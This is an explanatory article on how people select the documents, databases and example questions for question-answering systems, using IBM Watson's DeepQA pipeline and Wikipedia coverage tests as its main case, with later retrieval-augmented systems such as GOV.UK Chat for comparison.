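# How people choose the sources for question-answering systems such as IBM Watson, and how those choices shape the answers

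## How a question-answering system uses its sources

A question-answering system is software that answers questions asked in ordinary language, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Most of these systems look for answers in a corpus, a collection of texts assembled beforehand, such as encyclopedia articles, clinical guidelines or a company's manuals. They may also draw on databases, and their builders usually tune them on example questions with accepted answers. People choose all of this material, and how well the system answers depends in large part on their choices.

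IBM Watson is unusually well documented because its builders published how it worked and measured what its sources contributed. IBM Research took up the project in 2007 to build a system that could play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* at champion level. In February 2011, Watson won a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful players (Gliozzo, Biran and colleagues, *Semantic Technologies in IBM Watson*, 2013). PBS (2011) reported the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. A *Jeopardy!* clue describes something without naming it, on almost any subject, and a contestant who responds wrongly loses as much money as a right response would have earned. Watson had no access to the web during play, so it could use only what IBM's team had loaded in advance.

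### From clue to answer

IBM called Watson's software design DeepQA. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a pipeline in which each stage passes its results to the next. *Finding needles in the haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues) explains how Watson searched, using the clue "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick", whose answer is *The Sting*.

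The system first analyzes the question. It parses the grammar of the clue and finds the word that stands in for the answer, here "flick". That word also gives the type of answer wanted, a film. The system then picks out two relations the film must satisfy: that Redford acted in it and that Newman did.

Watson builds its search queries from this. The main query holds the content words of the clue, with double weight on the two actors' names and a weight of 1.5 on "flick". A shorter query holds only "depression era grifter flick", because the description of the answer is sometimes nearly enough to identify it on its own. Watson uses these queries in several kinds of search. A document search looks for whole articles that match the clue, because an encyclopedia article about *The Sting* will probably mention both its stars and its setting. A passage search retrieves stretches of one or two sentences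 from anywhere in the corpus, and a variant looks only inside articles whose titles appear in the clue, such as those on Redford and Newman. Watson also looks up each actor's films in a database and raises the score of any film that appears in both lists.

Watson next extracts possible answers, called candidate answers, from the text its searches return. When the document search matches an encyclopedia article, the article's title becomes a candidate. From passages, Watson takes phrases that are titles of Wikipedia articles, or words that are linked in a Wikipedia page. The database lookup yields candidates directly. In the version that Ferrucci and colleagues describe, a clue produced several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and a quick filter chose about 100 for close examination. The others went to the final ranking with only their preliminary scores.

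For each candidate that passes the filter, Watson searches the corpus again with the candidate as a required term in the query. It looks for supporting passages, which are sentences that contain both the candidate and words from the clue. This second search is important for this clue because Redford and Newman also starred together in *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid*. Watson therefore needs more than a list of films with both actors to settle the answer, such as text about grifters and the Depression.

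Scoring programs then compare each candidate with its evidence. Watson had more than 50 of these programs in 2010, and Ferrucci and colleagues show how they can disagree. In their example, the clue is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one retrieved passage is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One program counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to rare ones. Another measures the longest similar sequences of words. These two programs give "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score because both names are in the same sentence. A third program compares grammatical structure and scores "Nixon" higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon.

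Other scorers check facts. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a comparison of dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Watson also takes the reliability of sources into account. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia had the higher search scores because the news had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Argentina, the right answer, scored higher on geography, supporting passages and source reliability. The frequency of a claim is thus a poor guide in a corpus that contains a lot of news, and Watson needed other evidence to correct for it.

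Finally Watson merges candidates that are different names for the same thing, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", and combines the scores of each candidate into one number. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the formula, which is a standard logistic regression:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_0 + \sum_{m} \beta_m x_m\right)}}$$

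Each $x_m$ is one of the candidate's scores, $\beta_m$ is the weight on that kind of score, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The result is Watson's confidence, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the candidate is correct. The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the answer. Watson pressed the buzzer only if that confidence exceeded a threshold, which a separate game-strategy program computed from the state of the match.

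### Why a missing candidate is a lost question

Once the system has its list of candidate answers, no later stage can add to it. The scorers and the ranking can move *The Sting* up or down only if a search has found it. If no search has, Ferrucci and colleagues write, the system "has no hope" of answering.

A question-answering system can miss the correct answer through a source failure, in which the corpus does not contain or support the answer, or a search failure, in which the corpus contains the answer but the system does not retrieve or extract it. Chu-Carroll and colleagues describe a search failure on a clue that asked which animal lardo comes from and mentioned in passing that the chef Mario Batali serves it. Batali's name dominated the search results, and "pig" never became a candidate answer. Adding more text about pigs to the corpus might not have helped.

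IBM's team had Watson generate many candidate answers in the early stages and relied on later scoring to pick out the right one. The team aimed to have the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Each additional candidate takes computing time, and early versions of Watson needed two hours per question on a single processor. The team spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to bring this down to between three and five seconds. Wrong candidates can also outrank the right one. Adding a source may therefore help Watson answer some questions but cause it to get others wrong, so the team tested its sources before keeping them.

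Watson's builders used three measures to see where questions were being lost:

- Candidate recall is the share of questions for which at least one correct answer is among the candidates. The Watson papers call it candidate binary recall.
- Accuracy is the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct.
- Precision@70 is the share of correct answers among the 70% of questions on which the system is most confident.

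Candidate recall, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the system's candidates, sets a ceiling on accuracy. Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested Watson on 3,344 clues it had not seen before, excluding puzzles and other special types, and found a candidate recall of 87.17% and an accuracy of 71.32%. Watson therefore missed about 13% of the questions because the right answer was not in its list when scoring began. On another 16%, it had the right answer but ranked a wrong one higher. Better sources can reduce both kinds of error because they supply candidates and the passages that support them.

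Unlike accuracy, Precision@70 also measures how good a system's confidence scores are. Suppose two systems each get 40 of 100 questions right. If the first has perfect confidence scores, all 40 of its right answers are among the 70 it is most confident about, and its Precision@70 is 57%. If the second system's scores are uninformative, its Precision@70 is about 40%. On *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant can stay silent, better confidence scores can win more money. Murdock and Tesauro point out in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that a right answer ranked second or fifth earned nothing on the show, but is useful in professional settings to someone who reads a short list of answers with the evidence for each.

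### Three kinds of material

Engineers choose Watson's texts, structured resources and example questions separately, and they affect answers in different ways. People often call all of them training data, which obscures these differences.

Watson's corpus was a collection of texts that included encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, newswire articles and literary works. IBM's team indexed these texts beforehand, and the system retrieved passages from them for each clue. If someone removes an article from the index, the system can no longer draw candidate answers or evidence from it.

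Structured resources hold information in a fixed form that software can query without interpreting prose. Watson used DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia; WordNet, which records relations between the meanings of English words; and YAGO, an ontology, or formal list of kinds of things and the relations between them. Such resources can supply an answer directly, as in the lookup of Redford's films, but only when the software recognises a relation in the clue that the database covers, which was rare on *Jeopardy!*. Watson used them more often to score candidate answers. If a clue asks for an Asian city, geographical data support Beijing and count against Sydney. IBM also built PRISMATIC, which falls between text and structured data because software extracted its relations from a large body of text. When text searches failed on a clue about a pair of sense organs in the sea horse,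 PRISMATIC returned "eyes" simply because eyes are among the sense organs that texts mention most often.

Question-answer pairs are example questions with their accepted answers, and they are the only material Watson was trained on in the machine-learning sense. The team ran the system on about 25,000 past clues and marked every candidate answer as right or wrong. According to Gondek and colleagues, this gave 5.7 million labelled examples, or roughly 230 candidates per clue, each with 550 numerical features. A learning procedure then set the weights $\beta_m$ in the formula above to separate the right candidates from the wrong ones as well as possible. The weights reflected how far each kind of evidence could be trusted, but the answers to new clues still had to come from the texts and databases.

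Because the weights come from particular questions, they fit questions of that kind best. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried DeepQA on questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Its accuracy was about 35% with its *Jeopardy!* settings and exceeded 60% after the researchers added some components made for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. The experiment shows that a system can need new example questions when its task changes, but not how much of the gain came from the retraining alone.

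### Language models that search a corpus

Most question-answering systems now use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which has made the word "sources" more ambiguous. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well how the text continues. The parameters then hold many facts from the text, but not the documents themselves. The finished model can often state one of these facts, but it has no page to look up, and nobody can correct the fact by deleting the document it came from. The pretraining text also stops at some date, so it does not cover later events.

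Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model a corpus to work from. The operator splits documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search component finds the passages that match it best, by shared words or by a numerical comparison of meaning, and the software gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from these passages, often citing them. If the operator replaces an outdated guideline in the index, the system can use the new one the same day, with no change to the model.

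Retrieving passages for a language model resembles the first half of Watson's pipeline, and the choice of documents matters for the same reasons. When the corpus had no answer, Watson could only rank what its searches had produced. A language model can still write a fluent reply from its parameters. That reply may well be correct, but a reader cannot easily tell that the corpus contributed nothing to it, so gaps in the sources are harder to notice. The retrieved passages may also contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Different organizations usually control the two bodies of text. For example, a hospital that sets up such a system can choose the guidelines it searches, but the company that made the model chose the pretraining text.

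Evaluators check attribution, the link between an answer and its source passage, as well as the answer itself. TREC's track for these systems drew more than 150 submissions in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists attribution among the things to verify, along with the relevance of the passages and the completeness of the response. The track uses one large collection of web pages, MS MARCO V2.1, so the teams did not have to choose a collection themselves.

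### Why few researchers had studied the choice of corpus

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its organisers have traditionally handed out the documents along with the task. NIST's *TREC 2002 QA Data* (2002) names the AQUAINT collection as the corpus for that year's question-answering tasks and says the main task's questions came from the logs of two web search services. AQUAINT held about one million newswire articles. Teams could also consult the web, but they had to justify their answers from the collection.

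Reusable test collections let researchers run reproducible experiments and compare retrieval techniques (Lin and Katz, 2006). If every team searches the same million articles, a difference in their scores comes from the software. But such an experiment cannot show how the systems would have performed with different documents. CLEF and NTCIR, comparable evaluations in Europe and Japan, also supplied a corpus. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, attributes the lack of attention to source selection to this practice of supplying the documents. Some researchers had gone beyond the supplied documents, mostly to see whether text from the web would help.

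*Jeopardy!* offered thousands of past clues but no documents. IBM's team first tried its existing question-answering system, PIQUANT. A group of four had developed it over six years, largely for TREC, where it had answered about a third of the questions correctly. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. The corpus for this trial contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, but not necessarily the evidence to support them. A name can occur somewhere in a million articles without any sentence that connects it to the facts in the clue. The team needed better software and texts that stated those facts in a form the software could find and match.

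## Why people choose the sources, and who does which part

*Jeopardy!* didn't supply any documents, so IBM's team had to find its own. The team had four main reasons to choose its sources rather than load every text it could get and leave the sorting to Watson's scorers. First, what counts as relevant depends on what the system is for. Second, a corpus doesn't show what is missing from it. Third, someone has to be responsible for the use of other people's texts and data. Fourth, Watson had to respond within seconds, without the web. The need for speed came mostly from the contest and the hardware of the time. The other three reasons still hold, though software can now do much of the work.

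### Relevance depends on the purpose

Whether a text helps or harms a system often depends on what the system is for. IBM's team loaded the Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang written by its users, to help Watson with informal English, but Watson could not distinguish clean terms from profanity. Dice Insights' *When IBM's Watson Learned Too Much About Natural Language* (2013) quotes *Fortune* as reporting that the team built a filter to stop Watson swearing and removed the dictionary. The dictionary's definitions may well have been accurate, and a system for linguists might need them, but they were unsuitable for a television quiz.

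Business systems also have narrow purposes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), an interview study, found that companies mostly used retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions and typically designed each system for a specific use in a limited domain. A repair manual that helps a system for mechanics would hinder one that answers questions about parental leave.

In medicine the choice can be harder because good sources have different strengths. Slides on NIST's website about adapting Watson to medicine describe the choice of content as a "tradeoff between reliability and recency". A textbook has usually been checked more thoroughly than a new research article, but it may not mention a recently approved drug. How much weight each deserves depends on whether the system is meant to teach students or help doctors choose among current treatments.

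Software can partly work out the purpose for itself from example questions. If a few thousand questions represent what users will ask, software can measure whether a new text helps to answer them, without anyone reading the text first. But such a test covers only what the questions and the scoring capture. A measure of accuracy would not have caught the problem with the Urban Dictionary, because an obscene word can be a correct answer.

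Someone therefore has to supply the purpose, whether as instructions, sample questions or rules about what to leave out, but this does not mean a person must judge every document. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) takes a similar position on building structured knowledge. It calls human oversight indispensable and recommends that experts define their intent before automation begins and check the output afterwards. It also says that the current reliance on teams of knowledge engineers and domain experts needs to change.

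### A corpus holds no record of its gaps

Software can count how many documents a corpus has on each topic, but only for topics that the corpus already covers or that someone has listed. A low confidence score doesn't show that a text is missing either, because Watson's confidence could also be low when the search had missed the answer or the evidence for it was weak. When IBM's team analyzed the questions for which Watson had no correct candidate in early 2008, it found a fairly even split between source failures and failures of search or extraction, according to Chu-Carroll and colleagues. Adding texts would therefore have addressed only about half of those misses.

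Software can find gaps if it has information from outside the corpus. *Corpus Quality Analysis* (Allen, Freed and colleagues, 2016), an IBM patent application, describes a program that would do this by gathering statistics on the questions a system answers wrongly, generating similar questions, and measuring what fraction of the documents in a new collection cover them. The inventors wanted to help companies decide which collections were worth licensing and possibly how much to pay. The application is evidence that IBM thought the task could be automated, but it describes a design and doesn't show whether the program chose well.

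A program can also find gaps in the sources when it has questions that expose them. People have an advantage before those questions exist. An oncologist, for example, can list the cancers and treatments that a new system must cover without waiting for it to fail.

Other gaps cannot be filled from any collection. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on running retrieval-augmented systems, points out that some knowledge in fields such as law and scientific research exists only as the undocumented experience of specialists. It proposes treating these specialists as a source the system can consult alongside its documents. Better selection software would not remove the need for them, because it can only select from what has been written down.

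### Someone has to be answerable

Owners of texts may require a licence, and documents may contain personal data. Software can help, for example by checking licence terms or removing files that contain names and addresses. But a licence is an agreement between people or organizations, and when something goes wrong, a regulator or an injured customer needs someone to hold responsible.

In GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the British government's published guidance, this responsibility is separate from the sorting. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record of the system, names the Director of Products and Services as the system's senior responsible owner. It names the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, as the data controller, the body legally responsible for how personal data are used. About 100,000 of the website's more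 than 700,000 pages reach the chatbot's index. Software removes whole documents when their metadata, such as the document type, suggest they are likely to contain personal data. It also removes content that the service considers unsuitable for a chatbot.

The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that removing personal data counts as processing it, so an organization has to account legally for this filtering even though a program carries it out. The notice directs people to the privacy notices of the departments that publish their information.

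A program can estimate how often a source is right if it has enough checked answers to compare, but that doesn't show whether the source is official. A tax office's current guidance is official because the tax office issued it, even if many websites repeat last year's version. Someone must tell the system which publisher has that authority.

Law and the way institutions work require an answerable person or body, so progress in AI does not remove that need. The person or body does not have to select documents one by one. A director can approve a rule that software then applies to 700,000 pages. Whoever approves the rule needs some way of knowing how well it works, and the official record mentions a separate paper on the filter's method and effectiveness.

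### Speed and the offline rule

Ferrucci and colleagues note that Watson had to respond to each clue within seconds and without using the web, whereas teams at TREC had a week to answer 500 questions.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues considered the web a potentially useful source because it covers so much and repeats facts in many forms. They argued against using all of it, partly because searching such a large collection fast enough for the quiz would have taken a great deal of hardware. Their other reason was that earlier experiments had shown that adding sources indiscriminately might not improve a system's answers, or might even make them worse.

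The hardware limits of the time and the contest's offline rule don't apply to an ordinary help desk today, whose software can search the live web if its operator allows it. Irrelevant or misleading text is still a danger, because faster computers can retrieve it too.

People also select sources for reasons other than speed. GOV.UK Chat runs on rented cloud servers and doesn't have to beat a quiz-show buzzer, yet it leaves out about six-sevenths of the website's pages. The reasons in the official record are personal data and unsuitability for a chatbot, not the cost of a larger index.

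### Can a system learn to discount poor sources?

A serious objection to choosing sources so carefully is that Watson's ranking could compensate for poor ones. It learned from past clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence, including the reliability of the source. If a poor source regularly led to wrong answers, the system could learn to give it less weight, so the builders could include it anyway.

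Watson's test results give this objection some support. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly, compared with 50.0% without its 50 evidence scorers. Weighing evidence after the search therefore added about 21 percentage points, but this gain came from every kind of evidence, including dates, geography and grammar. Removing any single scorer changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the scorer for source reliability was among those tested, either its contribution was small or other scorers largely made up for its absence.

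Supporters of human choice can reply that the system learns these weights from questions and answers that people chose. Suppose a medical system has a textbook and a stream of new research articles, and all its training questions concern diseases doctors have understood for decades. The textbook will almost always support the right answer and the articles seldom will, so the system will learn to favor the textbook. When a doctor then asks about a drug approved this year, the learned weight counts against the articles, the only source that mentions it. More training on the same questions would not reveal the error, because the weight is correct for those questions.

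People also need to judge which answers to accept. Ferrucci and Brown (2012) explain in *AdaptWatson* that Watson sometimes found a correct answer that was missing from the answer key. Unless an expert corrected the key, the evaluation would count that answer as wrong. Experts could also check whether the evidence was relevant, since a system can reach the right answer through a passage that does not support it.

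Newer software can edit the collection itself as well as adjust weights. In *Training a Knowledge Base*, Pan and Yu (2026) had an AI agent answer questions from a store of documents. After each question, they showed the agent the correct answer and let it edit the store. They tested the results on fictional worlds so that a language model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Accuracy rose steadily as the agent's indexes covered more of the corpus, and training on more questions widened that coverage.

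The agent did the editing, but it still needed questions with correct answers to learn from. For a fictional world, the program that generates the facts can also supply the answers. A hospital would have to get them from clinicians or from clinicians' records.

The reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that people must choose the documents. They can instead choose questions and check answers, which may take far less work than reviewing a million articles. For *Jeopardy!*, the writers had already produced questions and answers for the show, and IBM's team could sample them at random. Even with a learned ranking, the builders still have to deal with licences and personal data, and the ranking cannot make up for a text that nobody has added.

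### Who did what on the Watson project

IBM's publications differ in how much of the selection they attribute to software. Ferrucci and colleagues, who built Watson, call content acquisition "a combination of manual and automatic steps". *The Era of Cognitive Systems* (High, 2012), an IBM guide for business readers, states that the process of loading texts into Watson also "curates" them, removing pages that are outdated, irrelevant or potentially unreliable. A reader of the guide could easily conclude that Watson chose its own sources.

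The work began with example questions. People did most of the reading and described the kinds of questions Watson would face, with some help from statistics on the types of answer the clues required. The team then assembled a first corpus, and software extended it with passages from the web. The team preferred to use existing texts and databases unchanged, because *Jeopardy!* required so many types of answer that building special resources for the common ones would have left more than half of the problem unaddressed.

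IBM later turned its way of working into a method for adapting Watson to new fields, called AdaptWatson. Ferrucci and Brown assign its steps to three groups:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build the current version, train its ranking and run it on test questions | Systems engineers |
| Check the answers, the answer key and, where needed, the evidence | Domain experts |
| Sort the errors by cause and estimate what fixing each kind would gain | Researchers |
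| Find and evaluate new sources, and decide how software should analyze them | Researchers |
| Process and index the new sources | Systems engineers |
| Develop and test new algorithms | Researchers |

The team repeats these steps until the system reaches its performance target. Researchers choose the sources rather than domain experts, partly because a source for Watson had to be both sound and usable by the software. The researchers looked at a text's tables, cross-references and organization, such as whether an article on a disease had separate sections for diagnosis and treatment. A doctor could judge whether the article was medically correct, but not whether Watson could extract an answer from it. Doctors contributed their judgment later, when the system produced its answers.

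The team also limited which questions its researchers saw. According to Brown and colleagues, researchers studied one set of clues to find problems but never looked at the clues for training and final testing. Otherwise they might have fitted the system to those particular clues, and its scores would have been a poor guide to how well it could answer new ones. The same precaution matters when choosing sources, because anyone who has read the test questions can find a book that happens to answer them.

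This method needs many questions with known answers. Ferrucci and Brown warn that developing general algorithms for a field is very hard, if not impossible, without enough of them. The method also needs expensive staff. More than two dozen researchers and engineers worked on Watson, and the report identifies experimental research as the most expensive part of adapting it. IBM expected that part to shrink as it built up methods that worked.

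### Watson Curator and its product-support example

Few companies that bought Watson for a call center could have hired a comparable research team. In October 2014 IBM introduced Watson Curator, an online service that helped a customer's own staff prepare a collection of documents. IBM gave the example of an insurance risk analyst who reviews documents and adds context so that underwriters across the company get better answers.

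The product's documentation, also from IBM, describes three roles. A content curator defines the collection and manages the work. A data expert knows what files the company holds and how to find them. A domain expert judges material that requires knowledge of the subject. The service sorted documents into four phases:

- Collected: new documents that are ready for someone to curate.
- Working: documents that the curator has sent for closer review.
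- Curated: documents that the team has accepted.
- Excluded: documents that the team has rejected.

The documentation gives the example of a company that is launching a product and wants its customer service staff to answer questions about it. The content curator, John, first defines the scope of the collection. He and Dieter, the data expert, look at a map of all the company's data and apply one filter after another until a manageable amount is left. The remaining documents enter the collected phase.

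John classifies some of these documents himself and moves them to the curated phase. Others require technical knowledge, so he moves them to the working phase and sends them to Swetha, the domain expert, with instructions. She checks whether they are relevant and useful. She labels the accepted documents by topic, and they become part of the curated set. She excludes the rest because they fall outside the scope John set at the start.

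John then looks at statistics on the collection, decides it has too few white papers (detailed reports on a product or technology) and asks Dieter for more. They filter the company's files again and find a small set of word-processing documents that could fill the gap. Before adding them, they produce a report of how they assessed and filtered the files, in case an auditor asks. The new documents go through the collected phase like the earlier ones. John reviews them, checks the statistics again and declares the collection complete. In the final scene, Preston, a customer service representative, uses Watson to answer a caller's questions, and the answers come with very high confidence.

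IBM wrote this scenario to explain its product, so it contains no evidence that the process improved anyone's answers. It does clearly show where people's judgments enter the process. Swetha excludes material based on how John defines the scope, and Dieter's filters determine what either of them sees. If Dieter filters out a useful document, the expert who might have recognized its value never sees it.

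John finds the gap by counting the documents of each kind. This is a weakness, because he never tests the system with customers' questions. The missing white papers may contain nothing that customers ask about, while a collection whose document counts look fine may not answer a common question. In AdaptWatson, the search for new sources came after an analysis of wrong answers. That required test questions and people to study the results, whereas John needed only the collection and a colleague who knew the company's files. For a new product, there may also be few real customer questions to test with.

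### Who does the work now

The government began a soft launch of GOV.UK Chat, a larger and more recent example, in March 2026. By mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

Government departments, not the chatbot's builders, write and publish the guidance it uses as sources. The website's publishing system sends each new or changed page to the search index unless the filters exclude it. A civil servant who updates a page on driving licences therefore also maintains the chatbot's corpus.

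The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes who does which part of the work on its chatbot. Data scientists develop the search and test each change. They reviewed every type of document on the website and decided how much weight each should get, working with content designers and information architects, who specialize in how the site presents and organizes its material. The software uses these weights to rank pages, so that current and relevant guidance appears above pages that merely resemble the question. Subject experts from the service and other departments assess the chatbot's answers.

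Some of the staff have roles with no counterpart in AdaptWatson or the Watson Curator example. Red teams, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, try to make the chatbot produce unsafe or inappropriate answers. Legal advisers helped develop the safeguards that screen questions and answers. Anthropic, which supplies the language model, gave advice and engineering support, but the Government Digital Service says that no outside company received access to data for developing the chatbot.

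As in AdaptWatson, domain experts mainly judge answers. But people now set by hand some of the weights that Watson would have learned. The GOV.UK team uses its test questions and ideal answers to evaluate the chatbot, not to train it. Setting weights by hand makes it easier to explain to a department or a minister why one type of document is preferred to another, but the weights can be wrong in ways that only testing or a complaint will reveal.

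The website is too large to treat the way Swetha treated her documents. The Government Digital Service says that with hundreds of thousands of pages, it cannot make fixes for particular questions, and every improvement must work across the whole site. IBM's researchers had a similar policy, and called narrow fixes "mole whacking". People therefore choose sources by type of document, and a badly written or misleading page can pass every filter.

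Companies have automated much of the routine upkeep as well. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that draws on help articles, learning content and product documentation. Software splits these documents into passages, labels them by product, language and date, and indexes them. Each refresh replaces the version used for searching, but the company keeps the old one. A language model decides when to search and what to search for. The software can remove an article from search if it is missing from the latest version, but if the help team leaves an outdated article in place, the next refresh will load it again with a new date.

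## Choosing a first corpus from sample questions

A team that has no ready-made documents can begin with the questions its system must answer. IBM's researchers took a random sample of past *Jeopardy!* clues, identified the kinds of answers they called for, and measured how many of those answers an existing collection covered. They then ran Watson on that collection to see how many clues it could answer.

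Random sampling keeps unusual clues in proportion. Someone choosing examples by hand might pick a lot of puzzle clues, such as those whose answer is a pair of rhyming words, because they are memorable. Ferrucci and colleagues report that these make up only 2–3% of all clues.

Ferrucci's team also extracted the word that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "film", from 20,000 random clues. They found 2,500 different words, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. About 12% of the clues had no such word. Chu-Carroll and Fan, in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, count 5,000 types in 20,000 clues, and more than 60% of those types occurred only once. The two papers probably distinguished types by different rules, but both report many rare ones. The 200 most common types covered nearly 80% of TREC's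 questions.

A collection of film guides or atlases would therefore have covered only a small part of the quiz. But Chu-Carroll and colleagues noticed that within each subject, most clues were about topics that interest a general audience. Wikipedia's volunteers also write about what interests them, so the researchers tested how well Wikipedia matched the clues.

### Counting the answers that have an article

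The researchers checked whether the accepted answers to 3,500 random clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. All but 4.53% (about 159) were. Some of the missing answers were lists, such as "Indiana, Wisconsin, and Ohio". Others were invented for puzzle clues, such as "level devil", or were phrases such as "get your dog to heel". A second encyclopedia would hardly have helped with these.

This test takes little work, because a program can compare thousands of answers with a list of titles without anyone reading the articles. It also suited Watson, which used article titles as candidate answers. But an article whose title matches an answer may be about something else. For example, Wikipedia had an article called "Raised" about a term in phonetics, which doesn't help answer a clue about raising buffalo.

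Even an article on the right topic may lack the fact in the clue. One clue describes an object with the motto "Non Sanz Droict" that Shakespeare helped his father obtain. The answer is a coat of arms. Wikipedia has an article on coats of arms, so the clue counts as covered, but Chu-Carroll and Fan found nothing in that article to support the answer. The evidence was in other articles, including one on Shakespeare's life. For some clues, the answer has an article but the fact appears nowhere in Wikipedia. Counting titles does not separate these cases from easy ones, such as a clue about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and received a pardon from Ronald Reagan in 1972. The article on Merle Haggard mentions all of this.

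Chu-Carroll and colleagues treated the title count as a rough upper bound on how useful Wikipedia could be. They said it was a strong assumption that an article contains the facts in the clue.

### What Watson could answer from Wikipedia alone

The researchers used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2010, with 3.5 million articles and 13 GB of text, as their baseline corpus. They ran Watson on 3,508 new clues with Wikipedia as its only source for searches and supporting passages. Watson produced an average of 178 candidate answers per clue. A correct answer was among them for 77.1% of the clues, and the top answer was correct for 59.0%.

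These two figures also show how well Watson ranked the answers it had found, because accuracy is candidate recall multiplied by the share of found answers that Watson ranks first:

$$0.771 \times 0.765 = 0.590$$

Out of 1,000 clues, Watson would thus find a correct answer for 771 and rank it first for 590. It would miss 229 clues because it found no correct answer and another 181 because it ranked a wrong answer first. Watson had about as much to gain from finding more correct answers as from ranking them better. If it had ranked a correct answer first whenever it found one, its accuracy would have risen to 77.1%, and if it had found one for every clue and ranked them as well as before, its accuracy would have risen to 76.5%.

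The experiment overstates Wikipedia's value as a starting point. The researchers ran it after Watson's software had matured, and they used the same version for every collection they compared. Early in the project, when Watson's searches were cruder, the same articles would probably have produced fewer correct answers. Most of the scoring programs also still used sources other than Wikipedia.

Wikipedia had an article for about 95% of the answers in the first sample, but Watson found a correct candidate for only 77% of the test clues. The real gap is probably wider, because some of the answers without an article were made-up answers to puzzles, and the researchers left such puzzles out of the test.

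Chu-Carroll and Fan show where answers were lost. They also used the August 2010 version of Wikipedia, and tested Watson on 2,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and 575 TREC questions with non-numeric answers. The figures for titles in the first row come from their separate analysis of the two kinds of question.

| Share of questions for which | *Jeopardy!* | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| the answer is a Wikipedia title | 94.7% | 98% |
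| the search results contain the answer | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| the answer becomes a candidate | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Watson ranks the answer first | 59.3% | 49.4% |

On *Jeopardy!*, Watson lost about 6 percentage points between the search results and the list of candidates. The software was at fault, since the answer was in text that Watson had already retrieved. The 13-point gap between the first two rows may be because Wikipedia lacked the facts or because the searches missed them, and someone would have to read the articles to find out.

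The TREC questions had better title coverage than the *Jeopardy!* clues but lower accuracy. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the ranking, because Chu-Carroll and Fan used the same configuration for both sets. Still, anyone relying on title coverage would have wrongly predicted that Watson would do better on the TREC questions.

Search methods can easily make a corpus look incomplete. When Watson used only passage search, the standard method of the time, its candidate recall on Wikipedia was 64.7%, according to Chu-Carroll and colleagues. Adding two searches that use article titles raised it to 77.1% without adding any documents. A team that had only passage search might have attributed those 12 points to gaps in Wikipedia and looked for more text.

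### How many questions the count needs

The 4.53% comes from a sample, and another 3,500 clues would have given a slightly different figure. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ random questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.0453$ and $n = 3{,}500$, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the share of answers without an article, across all clues, is probably between 3.8% and 5.2%. Chu-Carroll and Fan's figure of 5.3% is just outside this range, but it also has a margin of error. If it came from 2,000 clues, like their other *Jeopardy!* results, chance could explain the difference.

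With only 100 questions, the margin would be about 4 points, giving a range of roughly 0.5% to 8.6%. The formula is also unreliable for a sample this small, because it would include only four or five missing answers. An exact calculation for five missing answers in 100 questions gives a range of 1.6% to 11.3%.

A hundred questions are enough to tell whether a collection covers most of the answers or only half of them, but too few to tell a collection that covers 93% from one that covers 96%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Checking the extra questions is little work when a program compares answers with titles, but a lot when an expert has to read the evidence.

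The formula for the margin of error accounts only for chance. IBM could sample clues from past Jeopardy! games because the match would use the same kind of clues. A company launching a product may have no customer questions to sample, so it might have to ask its engineers to invent some. Inventing ten thousand questions instead of a hundred would shrink the margin of error, but the result would still describe the engineers' questions, which may differ from those customers ask.

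### The first move into medicine

IBM had begun adapting Watson's software to medicine by the fall of 2010, before the *Jeopardy!* match, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that would help doctors explore a wide range of possible explanations, with the evidence for each, and reports results from the first steps towards it.

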